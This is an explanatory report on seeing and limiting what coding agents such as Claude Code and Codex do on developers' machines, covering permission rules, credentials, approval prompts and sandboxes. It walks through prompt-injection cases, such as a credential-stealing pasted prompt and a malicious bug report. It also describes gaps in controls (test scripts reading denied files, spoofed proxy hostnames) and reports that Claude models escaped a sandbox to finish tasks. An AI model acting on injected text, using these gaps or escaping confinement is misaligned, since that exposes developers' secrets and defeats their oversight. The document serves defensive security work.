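# Seeing and limiting what coding agents do on developers' machines

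## What a coding agent does on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit code, run commands and use other tools to finish a software task. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, both run in a terminal on the developer's own computer. The developer types a request in ordinary language, such as a description of a bug. The agent then searches the project, changes files and runs tests until the model produces a closing message. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that the broader term "AI agent" has no settled definition. It loosely describes an agent as something that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for somebody.

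A chat assistant only produces text, which has no effect until a person copies it somewhere. A coding agent removes that step. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction and adds that the developer can "watch, redirect, or step away" while the agent works. Most of the security problems start when the developer steps away, because the agent keeps using the developer's files and logins while nobody reads each command. The computer's monitoring software also dates from a time when people typed the commands themselves.

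### The agent loop

The language model usually runs on its provider's servers. It takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs on the developer's machine. It passes the model context, carries out its tool calls and applies permission rules. In Anthropic's product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. A tool call is the model's structured request for the harness to do something, such as read a file or run a command, and nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, places the operating system in a third layer beneath the model and harness because it runs the actual processes.

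*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is an engineer's account of the sequence in OpenAI's harness. Codex first assembles a prompt, most of which does not come from the user. The prompt contains general instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders and networks the shell tool may use, any standing guidance from the developer's files, and the current directory, followed by the user's request. Codex sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, Codex carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user. A session is one unbroken run of the agent, from the first prompt to the last action.

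Codex resends the conversation with each request, so it sends the contents of any file the agent reads to the model provider in the next request and again in later ones. A single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls, and when the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the limit on how much text it can process at once), Codex replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted version. The context at the end of a long session is therefore not a full record of what happened.

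A coding agent that mostly reads and writes code and seldom runs anything would probably perform worse. In an experiment cited in the UT Austin slides, LangChain, a maker of agent software, kept the model fixed and reworked the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a terminal, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single contribution came from a rule that the agent must run its checks instead of rereading its own code and declaring it correct. Running commands is a good part of what makes these tools work, so limiting commands makes them less effective.

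### One request, followed through

UT Austin also gives the example of a small repair. In one request, the developer asks the agent to fix how a program handles an empty search query and run the relevant checks. The terminal shows one interaction, but the operating system starts six processes beneath the agent's own. They search the project for the relevant phrase, run the tests that match it, compare the edited file with the last saved version, check the code's style, check its data types and finally run the whole test suite. Each has its own process number and returns its output to the harness.

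Those six are only the commands in the model's tool calls. The test suite runs the project's code, which may start a database, a browser or any other program. The tool call contains the command that starts the tests but doesn't record what the tests then do.

The files involved go beyond the source code and the tests. The agent reads its own settings, some from the project and some from the developer's home directory, and it writes as well as reads there. Agents keep session files on disk, and SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), by a security firm that studied these leftovers from an attacker's point of view, lists what they can hold: the user's requests, internal file paths, debugging output, and sometimes commands with credentials in them. (A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system.)

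The harness contacts the model provider over the network on every round of the loop. If a style checker is not yet installed, the agent may download it from a public package index. The tests may contact a staging server, and any outside tools the developer has connected to the agent make their own network connections.

How much of this the developer has to approve depends on the harness and its settings, so the same repair might interrupt the developer half a dozen times or not at all. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness needs approval before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands, and the developer can approve an action once or from then on. A built-in set of read-only commands runs without approval. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, reading and searching files inside the project needs no permission either, and in auto mode a classifier decides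 most permission prompts in the developer's place.

### Whose access the agent uses

Operating systems attach permissions to accounts. A harness normally runs under the account of the developer who starts it, and so does every process the harness starts. UT Austin's diagram of the three layers labels this "ordinary permissions". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents this as a selling point because the agent can help with anything the developer can do from the command line.

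A working developer's laptop holds other projects, some perhaps belonging to other clients, along with SSH keys that open remote servers, tokens that command-line tools store after a login, and forgotten downloads. An agent does not need to break into any of it. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details about the company's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The engineer had already signed in to AWS from the command line, so the agent used that login. This is a single anecdote from an early customer of HYPR, a vendor with a product for this problem. There is little reason to doubt it, though, because command-line tools ordinarily use whichever login they find.

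A developer can also run an agent on a remote machine or inside a sandbox, a boundary enforced outside the model that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. A sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

### What steers the model

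A coding agent's broad access is more worrying because text the developer didn't write can also steer the model. The loop puts the output of every tool call into the same prompt as the developer's request, and that output may be a web page, a bug report from a stranger or a comment in somebody else's code. Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Codex labels the messages in its prompt with roles of different priority, but these labels only guide the model, unlike a file permission, which the operating system enforces whatever the program attempts. Anthropic singles out prompt injection when it describes the risk of giving Claude Code so much access to a developer's files.

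Developers also add material to their agents on purpose:

- An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads as standing guidance. A project can have several, for the whole repository and for single folders.
- A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task.
- An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. It can change its list of tools in the middle of a session.
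- A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call, which can record or block it.
- A plugin is an installable package that can add skills, hooks and MCP servers to an agent.

The harness runs hooks whether or not the model asks for anything, which makes them useful as a control. But hooks are also programs running under the developer's account, so a bad one can itself do harm. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks for instruction files, settings, skills and hooks in both the developer's home directory and the project. A developer who downloads a project may therefore download part of an agent's configuration with it.

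### What endpoint security records

Many companies run security software called endpoint detection and response (EDR) on their employees' computers. When a program starts, EDR typically records its name, the full command, the account, the time and the process that started it. It also records changes to files and the addresses that programs contact. Security staff search these records for signs of an attack, and some patterns set off an alert. In July 2026, the trade outlet SecurityBrief Asia described the usual question as whether an application is malicious, suspicious or approved to run.

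Suppose a developer types the command that runs the test suite, and an hour later an agent issues the same command. The program, arguments, account and computer are the same both times, and all the software involved is approved. A commentator's blog post, *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026), goes so far as to say that the distinction between human intent and agent behavior "has largely collapsed at the endpoint".

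An analyst can often tell an agent's commands from those typed in a plain terminal, because EDR usually keeps process lineage, the record of which process started which. In UT Austin's example, all six commands descend from a process named after Codex. This is harder inside a code editor, where the agent's shell and the developer's own may both descend from the editor. Even a complete lineage leaves out the prompt, so an analyst can establish that an agent opened a file of credentials without knowing whether the developer asked for that, the model made a mistake, or a sentence on a web page triggered it.

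### How many commands

Phantom Labs, the research group of the security company BeyondTrust, made the best-known attempt to count this activity. Lagonsin (2026) reported the results in October in *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security on Pathfinder*. Over four weeks, coding agents on computers belonging to a sample of early customers requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts. That is about 9.7 commands per prompt, the same order of magnitude as the six commands in UT Austin's small repair.

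The count includes all commands requested, and as Trent notes, it does not show how many ran successfully. Some will have failed or been refused by the developer. The count may also understate activity, because harnesses such as Claude Code have separate tools for reading and searching files, which a tally of shell commands would miss. The average of 9.7 does not show how much sessions vary, and could result from a few long sessions with hundreds of commands each and many short ones.

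Phantom Labs also found that 85% of coding agent users had at least one MCP server invoked. Those users averaged 4.35 servers each, and one was connected to 36. Trent describes the 85% as users with a server configured, which is a looser condition because a configured server may go unused. In one mid-sized company, a typical user with any skills had around two dozen installed. Around half of skill installations came bundled in code repositories. This may be the more useful finding for security staff, because many skills reach a machine without anyone having installed them individually.

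BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells privilege management, software that controls what accounts and programs may do, and it published the figures alongside the launch of a product that applies the same idea to agents. BeyondTrust's *Agentic AI Identity Security Solution Overview* includes an advertisement for that product. The sample consists of the company's own early customers, who may not resemble other firms. The ratio is plausible, and anyone who has watched an agent fix a bug would expect something like it. But it does not support Trent's conclusion that agents generate "order-of-magnitude more privileged activity" than the prompts behind them. Phantom Labs counted all shell commands equally, whether they listed the files in a folder or deleted them. The figures do show that agents run so many commands, about ten per prompt, that reading every one would be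 a lot of work.

A company can limit or monitor a coding agent at different points in the agent's loop. It can give the agent less access and, under the rule of least agency, less freedom to act without asking. It can confine the processes that the harness starts, so that an agent influenced by injected text cannot steal the developer's SSH keys, an example from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. It can control which servers, skills and instruction files get into the prompt. Or it can let the agent work and keep records, from the harness or the operating system, that connect each command to the request that led to it.

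## Giving the agent less access and less freedom to decide

*The protection of information in computer systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for secure systems, including least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. This limits the damage from a bug, a misunderstanding or an attack, because a program that cannot open a file cannot leak or overwrite it. A coding agent that runs with all of a developer's access has far more than its task needs.

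In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends never giving agents broad access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In an invented example, a company gives an agent that installs software patches write access to nearly the whole file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. With write access only to the places where patches go, it could not have deleted them, however it interpreted the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's access should change as its task does, with explicit authorisation for any further access.

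### What least agency adds

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, but not how many steps it takes before somebody checks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives two reasons why reviewing permissions one at a time can miss the danger. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve somebody else's access. It may also combine harmless permissions into a harmful sequence, by reading in one place and writing in another, which triggers a process in a third.

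OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, connects most of the ten risks to a real incident. Several apply directly to coding agents, including misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of inherited credentials, unexpected code execution, and people approving something harmful because they trust an agent's polished explanation. The list also introduces least agency, which means giving an agent only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025). A related risk, "excessive agency", rose in OWASP's separate list for language model applications from eighth place in the first edition to sixth in 2025 and third in 2026, according to ThreatLocker, a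 security vendor.

Access and autonomy can vary separately. The same agent could run in any of these four ways:

| | Asks before acting | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Works in one project folder and waits for approval of each edit | Edits and tests a disposable copy of one project, on a machine with no credentials |
| Broad access | Runs under the developer's account, cloud login included, and waits for approval of each command | Runs under the same account overnight with approval prompts switched off |

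The choice is usually between an agent with broad access that asks for approval and an agent with narrow access that doesn't. Few people would defend letting an agent with broad access run overnight without asking, and approving every edit in a single folder is tedious for little gain. The agent with broad access is safe only as long as somebody reads its requests properly. The agent with narrow access needs no attention while it works, but somebody has to work out beforehand what the task requires.

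OWASP introduced least agency "without implementation guidance", according to an unsigned reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine identities, finds no single standard for it. Some teams apply the term only to permission to execute things, while others extend it to planning, memory and delegation.

A partial answer came in September 2026, when OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how a company can enforce policies through them, so that one policy works across different agents. The launch announcement, which Business Wire carried in May, names two people from the security vendor Zenity among the coordinators, though the specification is open source and no company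 controls it. The standard defines where a rule goes and how it takes effect, but someone still has to decide what an agent should be free to do when it fixes a bug.

### Permission rules

Developers already make that decision in the harness's settings. Anthropic documents three kinds of rule for Claude Code. An allow rule lets an action run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask for approval first, and a deny rule blocks the action. Each rule names a tool and may specify, in parentheses, which files, web domains or commands it covers. A deny rule that names only the tool removes that tool from the model's context.

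Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies every command for Amazon's cloud but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks that command. When the model joins several commands into one line, Claude Code splits the line. Every part needs permission, and one forbidden part blocks the whole line.

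The harness enforces these rules, not the model. Writing "never push code" in an instruction file influences what the model attempts, but a deny rule blocks the push even if the model attempts it. A company can also put rules in managed settings, which developers' own settings cannot override.

Take the repair of the empty search query again, and suppose that the project is written in JavaScript. Rules for that task might look like this, using only documented settings:

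```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/**)", "Edit(/tests/**)", "Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Bash(git push *)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

In Manual mode, the agent can search the project, change source files and tests, and run the tests without asking. It has to ask before it saves a commit, and Claude Code refuses an ordinary command to push the commit to a server. Claude Code also refuses to open the developer's SSH keys or the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords. The rules don't cover installing a new package, so Manual mode prompts for that. The last setting prevents anyone from switching to the mode that skips permission prompts.

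This is probably more access than the agent needs, but there may be no single minimum. Two sets of permissions can each be just enough for a task without either containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. It affected 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, and 3.2% of Google's. Ranking the permissions by level often doesn't settle which set to grant. For example, Microsoft's own scale puts a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that a program can call) on the same level as one that reaches 11. Shell commands have no such published tables, so the problem could be better or worse on a developer's machine.

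*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the plan before the permissions. If the agent can reproduce a bug with made-up data, there is no need to work out the narrowest access to the production database. This is sensible, but it takes some thought for every task, and a developer in a hurry may not bother. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate authorization schemes. A scheme has to do more than block attacks, because people will soon stop using one that keeps refusing legitimate work or slows everything down.

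### Two routes to the same file

The rules above leave a gap because an agent can reach a file through either the harness's own reading and editing tools or a shell command. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns its staff and students that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

Suppose the developer adds a rule that denies edits to a deployment file. Claude Code then blocks the model from changing that file with the editing tool. It usually also blocks common shell commands that name the file, because it applies file rules to the shell commands it recognises and to redirection, which sends a command's output to a file. But if the model runs a Python script that opens and changes the file, Claude Code detects only a command that starts Python, and the operating system allows the change.

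The bug-fixing rules let the agent edit the tests and run them without asking. Because a test is a program, these two permissions together let the agent run almost any code it can write, including code that reads the forbidden .env file. Each permission looks harmless on its own in a review. Removing either one would make the agent much worse at fixing bugs, so better rules alone won't solve this problem.

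Rules about commands are no more reliable, because they match the text of a command, and the same program can be started with different text. Anthropic states that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox when the limit has to hold. Permission rules still catch a cooperative model's mistakes when it writes the command in the usual way, and those may well be most of its mistakes.

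### Credentials

A company can also leave the agent free to act and change what its logins can do. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, looked at five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, and found four recurring failures:

- Agents, their subprocesses and any other program on the machine can read the credentials, and whoever copies one can use it from anywhere.
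- Safeguards run inside the agent they are supposed to restrain, so text that takes over the agent can also disable them.
- Credentials permit far more than the task requires, and for far longer.
- Services cannot tell the agent's actions from the developer's, and no record connects an action to the person who authorised it.

In one of the incidents, an agent read a malicious bug report in a public code repository, then opened the user's private repositories and published their contents. It could do this because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the repository under repair would have prevented this, even if the agent was completely fooled. An expiry time of, say, an hour limits how long a stolen token works, but it doesn't prevent harm within that hour.

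Such tokens seem to be the exception. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, published in 2025 by Astrix Security, a vendor. It found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access without handing over a password. The analysis counts each server once, however many people run it, so it is a better guide to what developers have published than to what is on a typical laptop. The figures are also a year old, but practice would have to have changed a lot since then for static keys to be unusual.

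Ganesan proposes a remedy based on passkeys, the login keys that stay inside a phone or laptop. A separate program on the developer's machine would hold a different key for each service in secure hardware. The developer would sign a mandate listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and an expiry date. When the agent tries to push code, the harness would supply the service's address from the live connection, so the model could not redirect the login elsewhere. The program would check the mandate and sign the request, and the service would return a short-lived token that works only with that key. For risky actions, the developer would also have to confirm on a phone or other device. Ganesan has not built this system but expects that it would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two.

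Simpler designs only keep the secret out of the model's context. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. The model names a connector, such as GitHub's, and a trusted component attaches the credential only to requests sent to that service's address. They ran 16 checks, and all came out as they had predicted. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential, and they found no secret in the program's environment, in the usual file locations or in requests to unrelated sites. Another connector failed to log in because it was misconfigured, but nothing leaked.

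This is a small test of a company's own product, in a hosted environment. On a laptop, a vault would help much less unless the developer also removed the logins that command-line tools have already stored there. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit: the vault hides a token from the model but doesn't reduce what the token can do, so an agent could still use it to delete a repository if the token allows that. On their risk scale, where 25 is the worst score, the vault lowers the risk of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connector with too many privileges only from 20 to 15.

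### Human approval

If the agent keeps broad access, safety depends on the person who answers its approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey platform, and discarded another 380 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. They asked respondents how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and, separately, how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The seven included running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading secrets.

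About half of the respondents (105 people) said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of those, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among less careful reviewers was 67%, but the sample is too small to show whether the two groups differ. How carefully people review code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review an agent's actions.

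The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who approves even one of seven kinds of action without checking. For single kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The figures are also self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar command can be reasonable. Approving access to secrets and other sensitive files without checking is harder to justify. Some 38% of the sample worked on production systems and 49% on projects with sensitive data, which is far from the low-risk use that the cyber security agencies recommend.

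Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers review more closely. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that informed users may watch the output and interrupt instead. A single survey can't establish cause, but this one gives little reason to expect much from awareness training. People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, so the developers who delegate the most may give approval prompts the least attention.

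Respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may simply be careful people, but a diff also shows what will change, and most approval prompts don't. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the typical prompt in real products is a bare command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and traces 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

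Some of those users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. The usual remedy is a "don't ask again" option, which in Claude Code can permanently allow a command throughout the repository. This reduces the number of prompts by letting the agent do more without asking, and the developer makes that choice in the middle of other work. Approving a whole plan at once also reduces interruptions, but the developer agrees to steps before their details exist. Vendors now also let a second model answer many of the prompts, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

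Developers seem to want limits on agents that work without their constant attention. In a survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Reliability was the most common theme, appearing in 66% of 175 answers, but 59% included a request for an agent whose actions developers could confine, see or undo. One respondent wanted to decide what the agent can access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Another asked for a log of actions to review later. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

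## Confining the agent with a sandbox

A sandbox comes close to what those developers asked for, a way to limit an agent without supervising every action. The developer or the company sets the boundary in advance, and the agent then works inside it, running whatever commands the task seems to need.

### The case for a hard limit

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because people give capable agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

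One way to limit the damage is to judge each action before it runs. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue, though most of the requests were probably harmless. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stops about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

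Those are respectable results for a filter, but some attacks give a filter nothing to detect. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by sending an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, either a file boundary around the credentials or a network rule that blocked the upload.

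OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that with a sandbox they no longer trust only the agent's intentions, because the agent is "operating inside enforced limits". In *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026), Bolin describes training and alignment as the foundation and the sandbox as a further layer, needed because running commands on the user's computer is one of the things Codex does most often.

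A limit that doesn't depend on the model matters most when the model is weak. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, points out that small, cheap models make more mistakes and are more likely to act on injected text. The sandbox also has to hold against strong models that try to get around it, since Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

This argument is sound because it rests on the same logic as least privilege. Anthropic and OpenAI do have an interest in it, since they sell agents and would like customers to leave them running. But a sandbox can't block disastrous deletions inside the project folder without also blocking useful ones, because the agent has to be able to write there.

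### Why files and network both need limits

Suppose injected text takes over the agent while it repairs the search bug. If the sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open, the agent can send out anything it can read. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read most of the machine, including SSH keys and the AWS credentials file. They also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Codex's default mode likewise lets commands read files almost anywhere. With these defaults, only the network limit prevents the agent from sending out a developer's keys.

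If the sandbox restricts the network but leaves files open, the agent cannot send the keys itself, but it can change a file that another program will run later, such as a shell's startup file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, any command the agent added there runs outside the sandbox with full network access. For a similar reason, Codex keeps some folders read-only even inside a project where the agent may write. These include .git, which holds scripts that Git runs automatically, and .codex, which holds the agent's settings.

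A developer can also forbid reading. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents named profiles, a feature still in beta in mid-2026, that combine file and network rules for the commands Codex runs. A profile for the search bug might look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "search-fix"

[permissions.search-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.search-fix.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
"~/.aws" = "deny"

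[permissions.search-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile extends a built-in profile that allows writing in the project and temporary folders. It then blocks access to the SSH keys, the AWS folder and the project's .env files. Network access stays off because neither profile turns it on.

This profile stops an agent from getting around permission rules by writing a test that reads a forbidden file. The test fails when it tries to open .env, whatever language it uses. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, Claude Code gets a similar result by merging the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. With the sandbox on, a rule against reading .env applies to the tests as well as to the harness's own reading tool.

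Even with both limits in place, if a command prints a file, its contents go to the model provider with the rest of the conversation.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces the limits on macOS, Linux and Windows, each of which needs a different mechanism. All three mechanisms are process sandboxes, which means the command runs on the developer's own system and with the developer's tools, but with fewer rights.

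On macOS, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, which comes with the system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs each command with a profile, a set of rules that matches the mode the developer has chosen. Changing the limits only requires a different profile.

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own restricted view of the file system. Folders outside that view are missing or read-only. Codex adds seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sandbox takes more setup on Linux than on a Mac. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, so an administrator has to make an exception, and inside a Docker container the sandbox may not start. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox,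 so a company that relies on it has to change that setting.

Sandboxing Codex was harder on Windows, and Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected the system's built-in options. AppContainer, the native sandbox, suits an app whose exact needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start a shell, Git, Python or almost any other program. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine without access to the developer's own project and tools, and it isn't available on Home editions of Windows.

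OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. Codex creates an identity that no person uses and gives it permission to write in the project folder. When a command tries to write a file, Windows checks that both the account running the command and an identity on the sandbox's list have permission. Restricting network access was harder. The first version changed settings so that ordinary tools would send their traffic to a dead address, but a program that ignored the settings or opened its own connection could still reach the network. Wiesen judged this too weak, even for programs that weren't malicious.

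Windows Firewall could block the traffic properly, but it could not apply a rule to the artificial identity. So Codex now creates two extra Windows accounts, one with outbound traffic blocked and one without, and runs each command under one or the other depending on whether the command is allowed network access. Setting this up requires administrator rights. Codex is designed to read whatever the developer can, but the new accounts could not read the developer's own folders, so OpenAI had to grant them access.

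With all these mechanisms, child processes inherit the sandbox's limits. If a sandboxed command starts the test suite and the test suite starts a database and a browser, they all run under the same limits. This is the main advantage over rules that match a command's text, because the developer doesn't have to predict what a script will start.

Sandboxing adds little delay. In October 2026, Unsloth, a maker of AI software, measured its own product and found that sandboxing added 50 milliseconds per call with bubblewrap, 110 with Seatbelt, and 164 on Windows with MXC, a newer sandbox that comes with recent versions of Windows 11. At about ten commands per prompt, the total is about 0.5 to 1.6 seconds, which hardly matters when the model itself takes far longer.

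### The network proxy

Most tasks need some network access, if only to install a package. Sandboxes usually provide it through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests from inside it. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy on the same machine. The proxy checks each hostname against an allowlist, a list of permitted hosts that starts empty. The permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to reach a host that isn't listed.

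Codex leaves network access off by default, but developers can easily misread its settings. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access to the internet, while turning on the proxy alone grants no access. To get an allowlist, the developer has to turn on both. Deny rules then always override allow rules. The proxy also blocks local and private addresses unless the developer makes an exception, so a command can't reach the company's internal network by accident.

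A hostname is weak evidence of where data is going. The proxy built into Claude Code doesn't decrypt traffic, so it cannot inspect what a command sends and relies on the hostname that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. It also warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can have an account and receive data. A company can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it then has one more sensitive system to run.

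Codex checks whether a permitted hostname resolves to a private address, but an attacker could point the hostname to a different address after the check. OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and recommends further controls at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects this kind of attack.

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. In Willison's prototypes, the proxy adds a key to requests to a particular host, so the key never enters the sandbox. Anthropic does something similar for Git when Claude Code runs in its cloud. The agent's environment holds only a limited credential, which the proxy verifies. The proxy also checks details such as which branch the agent is pushing to before it attaches the real token. These checks limit what the agent can do with the token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them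 before the agent starts.

### What runs outside the sandbox

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex cover mainly shell commands, not the whole agent. Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code's has to be turned on. The table also includes Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, which uses a virtual machine.

| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands the model runs, through the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, and every process they start | Built-in file and web tools; hooks; local MCP servers; language servers, which analyse code; plugin monitors; helper commands, such as the one for the status line; mods, which run their own code inside Claude Code |
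| Codex | Commands the model generates and every process they start | MCP servers and connected apps; the web search tool |
| Claude Cowork | Code the agent runs | The agent loop; local and remote MCP servers |

Claude Code's sandbox settings and permission rules are easy to confuse. The harness's Read tool and the tool that fetches web pages follow the permission rules, not the sandbox settings. Blocking a folder in the sandbox therefore doesn't stop Read from opening it, and the sandbox's allowlist doesn't limit the web tool. To protect a folder fully, a developer needs to write a permission rule and turn on the sandbox.

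In Claude Code, hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. OpenAI's documentation defines Codex's sandbox by what it covers, which is commands that the model generates. Hooks aren't among them, so it is safest to assume that they run outside the sandbox too. For connected apps and MCP tools, Codex relies on approval. It always asks for approval before a call that the tool's author has labelled destructive, so this protection depends on honest labelling.

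Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. In most Claude Code sessions, commands that the developer types are unsandboxed. So are commands on the developer's exclusion list, which often includes Docker because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude can ask to rerun it without the sandbox, though a company can turn this option off. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, and Anthropic tells Windows users to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's environment for running Linux on Windows.

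Developers can put an MCP server in a sandbox themselves. Anthropic has open-sourced its sandbox software, which can start any program within chosen limits. The "codex sandbox" command serves the same purpose, and Bolin uses an MCP server as the example. The developer puts the sandbox command in front of the one that normally starts the server, which then runs with restricted file and network access. Each server needs its own limits, though. One that connects to an issue tracker has to reach that tracker, and one that queries a local database needs an exception to the usual block on local addresses. Setting these limits for 36 servers on one machine would be tedious.

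### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. At that rate, a task that used to prompt the developer 50 times would prompt them about eight times on average.

Most of this reduction comes from Claude Code's auto-allow mode, which stops asking about commands that run inside the sandbox. The other mode enforces the same sandbox limits but still puts every command through the normal permission process, so the number of prompts would hardly change. Since users approved 93% of prompts, they would probably have approved most of the ones that auto-allow mode removed.

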